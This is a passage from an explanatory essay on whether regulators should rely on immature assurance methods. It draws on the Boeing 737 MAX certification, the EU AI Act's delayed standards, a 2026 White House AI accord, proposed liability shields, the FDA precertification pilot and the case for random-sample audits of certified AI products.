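Quarterly retests will catch defects introduced by updates, but they may do little about defects the tests can't detect. If each test had an independent 50% chance of catching a defect, four tests would catch about 94% of defects. But if every test misses the same half, four tests will still catch only 50%, even though the certificate will look better supported each quarter.

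## Should regulators rely on methods that are still immature?

A buyer who doubts a certificate can ignore it. A regulator or a judge sometimes can't, because the law may attach consequences to a pass. In the worked example, a scan reader that passes the check still has a 12.2% chance of a serious defect, but a law could lead people to treat it as sound in several ways:

- Officials may have to presume that a product meets the law if it follows a published standard, unless someone shows otherwise.
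- The regulator may let the developer's own staff approve parts of the product on its behalf.
- The developer may gain protection from lawsuits once an approved assessor has passed the product.

The chance of a defect is 12.2% in each case, but fewer people have a duty or a reason to look for it.

### What the FAA handed over to Boeing

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. For the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

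The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first described to the FAA a version that could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

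The inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no sign that they had told the agency.

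MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

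Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set those requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can end up with false confidence even when the method of safety analysis is good. Some FAA staff were relying on an assessment of an earlier version of MCAS, and the people best placed to correct them worked for Boeing, which wanted approval. Other countries' regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certificate. Aircraft safety analysis is a mature method, so the case is not evidence against immature ones.

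Regulators grounded the MAX, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the sensors show the nose too high. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, and required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

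The FAA now has to examine new features and untested assumptions about users before it can delegate their review. This rule would be hard to apply to AI because most of what a regulator would want to delegate involves such features and assumptions. Delegation is tempting because developers usually understand their models better than any regulator does.

### How a European standard leads to a CE mark

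The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, credit scoring and AI in many medical devices. Some are very general. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify a figure or how to measure it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing, explains that a system that conforms to a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the corresponding requirements once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. A developer then gets its product to market in three steps:

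1. It follows the standards, or finds another way to meet the requirements and explains why that way is adequate.
2. It assesses the system itself or hires a notified body, depending on the type of system.
3. It signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a hiring tool or credit-scoring system assesses its own product. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already need a notified body under other laws, including most AI scan readers. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, lists the kinds of system that a notified body can apply to assess. The list covers regulated products and biometrics, but not hiring or credit.

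A hiring tool that only its developer has examined could therefore carry the same CE mark as software that reads medical scans and has been assessed by an outside organization, called a notified body. The visible difference would be the notified body's four-digit number, which few job applicants would know to look for.

The presumption lets companies know in advance what will satisfy the authorities. Officials can still investigate a system and order its developer to fix or withdraw it, but the presumption makes them less likely to do so. It is also only as reliable as the standard. If the standard for scan readers used a test that missed half of all defective tools, a developer could follow the standard fully and still sell a defective tool.

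### The standards that were not ready

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development. The published standard covers how a developer organises its work, so a developer that follows it gets no presumption that its hiring tool is accurate.

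Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Omnibus, which it adopted that summer. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Its official text attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

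| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the new dates only as final deadlines. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan and give the standards bodies a reason to hurry, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

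There is a good case that the delay avoids empty compliance. Without it, two developers of hiring tools could have chosen very different measures of accuracy in August 2026, each reported good results, and each added the CE mark. An official who thought one measure was poor would have had no agreed standard to compare it with. The official-looking mark would have given employers a new reason to trust both tools.

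The case against the delay is that the longer postponement, 16 months, affects systems that are less likely to get any outside examination. Even a weak check does the most good for the people those systems judge. A tool that reads medical scans still has to pass a check under medical device law. A hiring tool, which gets the longer postponement, usually has no comparable check before sale, although data protection and discrimination laws apply to it.

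The delay will also last longer for some products. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. Under the European Union's text, a company that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type without further certification. A hiring tool first sold on 1 December 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while an identical one launched two days later would not be exempt. Developers may rush products out before the deadline or put off a redesign that would end the exemption. However, many AI products change so often that they will probably lose it, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't significantly changed.

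The EU could have postponed less of the AI Act. Some of the delayed duties don't depend much on a finished standard, such as keeping automatic logs and assigning a competent person to oversee the system. If those duties had started on time, without requiring the CE mark, regulators would have had records of real failures that standards writers could have used.

The delay also has critics who think the Act asks too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. That seems fair about the standards, since a later deadline does not settle how to measure whether a hiring tool is good enough. The EU's extensions for older medical devices similarly gained time.

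### The White House accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach to the most capable models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

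- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

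In early December, the six companies set a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also start by checking each company against standards it wrote itself.

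The accord does not define independence. Desai objects that it also does not say who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a demanding evaluator or the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent reviews of their work.

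Because Desai's firm sells AI assurance, such rules could bring it customers and keep out competitors. If the rules required formal accreditation, small research groups that are good at finding dangerous behavior in models might not qualify, although Desai accepts that the work needs their technical expertise. The objection doesn't depend on trusting Desai, because a promise to hire an "independent" auditor means little until somebody defines "independent".

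The missing definitions do limited damage for now, because a pass under the accord has no legal effect. They would matter much more if Congress later wrote the same loose wording into law and rewarded companies for favourable reports.

### Protection from lawsuits

Lawmakers could, for example, offer protection from lawsuits. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version gave certified developers a legal defence if someone sued them over an injury or damaged property. The bill did not pass the Senate that year.

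Other proposals and laws go less far. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation themselves, for instance through testing, and substantially follow a recognised risk-management framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence does not protect companies from lawsuits by injured customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. It has no legal force, and a law can require verification without protecting anyone from lawsuits.

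Supporters of legal protection reasonably argue that courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, so developers can't tell how much care will count as enough. A legal defence would give developers a clear target and a strong reason to volunteer for assessment. It could also reduce the adverse selection that undermined TRUSTe's seal, because careful companies would want the protection too.

If a certificate makes lawsuits harder to win, even without banning them, the developer has less reason to fix defects that the assessor misses. Suppose an AI product that reads medical scans has a hidden defect that would cause $5 million of harm and cost $1 million to fix. If injured patients would recover their losses in 40% of cases, the developer can expect to pay $2 million, so fixing the defect is cheaper. If the certificate lowers that figure to 15%, the developer can expect to pay only $750,000,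 so leaving the defect alone is cheaper.

Shielding developers from lawsuits does less harm when the check is better, because fewer defects are left for lawsuits to deter. American medical device law roughly follows this principle, since it generally shields only the makers of fully approved devices. An AI law could likewise protect only developers who undergo the deepest audits, because at the lowest assurance level a developer could hide a problem from the auditor and then use the resulting report as a defence. At a minimum, a developer who misled the auditor should lose any protection.

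Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of legal protection, for people who do safety research and audits in good faith and follow established best practices, and they want it to leave no liability gap. This is a safer starting point because it protects people who look for defects without making it cheaper for a company to leave those defects in place.

### Do regulators learn from early use?

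Supporters of an early start expect regulators to learn from using weak methods and then improve them. The FDA's software precertification pilot is a useful test of this expectation because the agency tried a new method and then stopped.

In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies for the pilot, including Apple, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. It planned to examine companies more closely and their individual products less closely. The FDA would assess a company's record in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then release lower-risk medical software with a shorter review or none, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

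In 2018, three senators questioned whether the FDA had the legal power to do this. The agency then tested its appraisals alongside ordinary reviews, so products in the pilot still needed normal authorisation. It ended the pilot in September 2022, reporting that it could not implement the approach under existing law and had been able to test it on only a few products. Congress would have to approve a new system of this kind.

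The pilot was a safe way to try an immature technique because no product skipped review because of its company's good reputation. For the same reason, the pilot could not show what would happen if products did skip review. After five years, the FDA had learned a lot about its legal powers, but little about whether well-run companies make safer software.

Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under a regulator's supervision, go further because real customers take part. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. A year later it reported that about 90% of the firms in the first group that had completed a test were moving towards a wider launch. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox.

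Both results measure firms' success, so they don't show whether customers were safer. The extra investment may have been sensible, since the firms had shown a regulator how their products worked. Investors may also have read admission to the sandbox as official approval of the product, which would be false confidence. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

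Every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Under the AI Act, a developer can use its sandbox report as evidence of compliance, and authorities must take the report positively into account. A sandbox could therefore help people discover that a test doesn't work, or it could help a developer get a CE mark faster by relying on that test.

Regulators can also become tied to a weak method. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) route was not a reliable way to screen devices for safety, and recommended replacing it. The FDA disagreed and kept it. By then, thousands of devices had reached the market through 510(k), and companies had planned new products around older ones. Replacing the route would have been expensive even for people who agreed with the criticism. The FDA could drop precertification much more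 easily because no company's business depended on it yet.

A law can make an immature method easier to drop by giving the presumption of conformity an expiry date, so that it lapses unless officials renew it with evidence. To get that evidence, they need to inspect certified products as well as uncertified ones, or they will never learn how many defects the certificate misses.

Regulators could learn a lot about a check's reliability from a small random sample of the tools that pass it. Suppose they believe that a check catches 95% of defective scan readers, so that only 1.4% of the tools that pass are defective. They choose 30 of these tools at random and examine them thoroughly enough to find any serious defect. If they are right about the check, they have about a two in three chance of finding no defective tools. If the check really catches only half, 12.2% of the tools that pass are defective,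 and the chance of finding none is about 2%. Thorough inspections are expensive, but 30 is not many for a national regulator. New York's state comptroller exposed New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law by rechecking only 32 companies.
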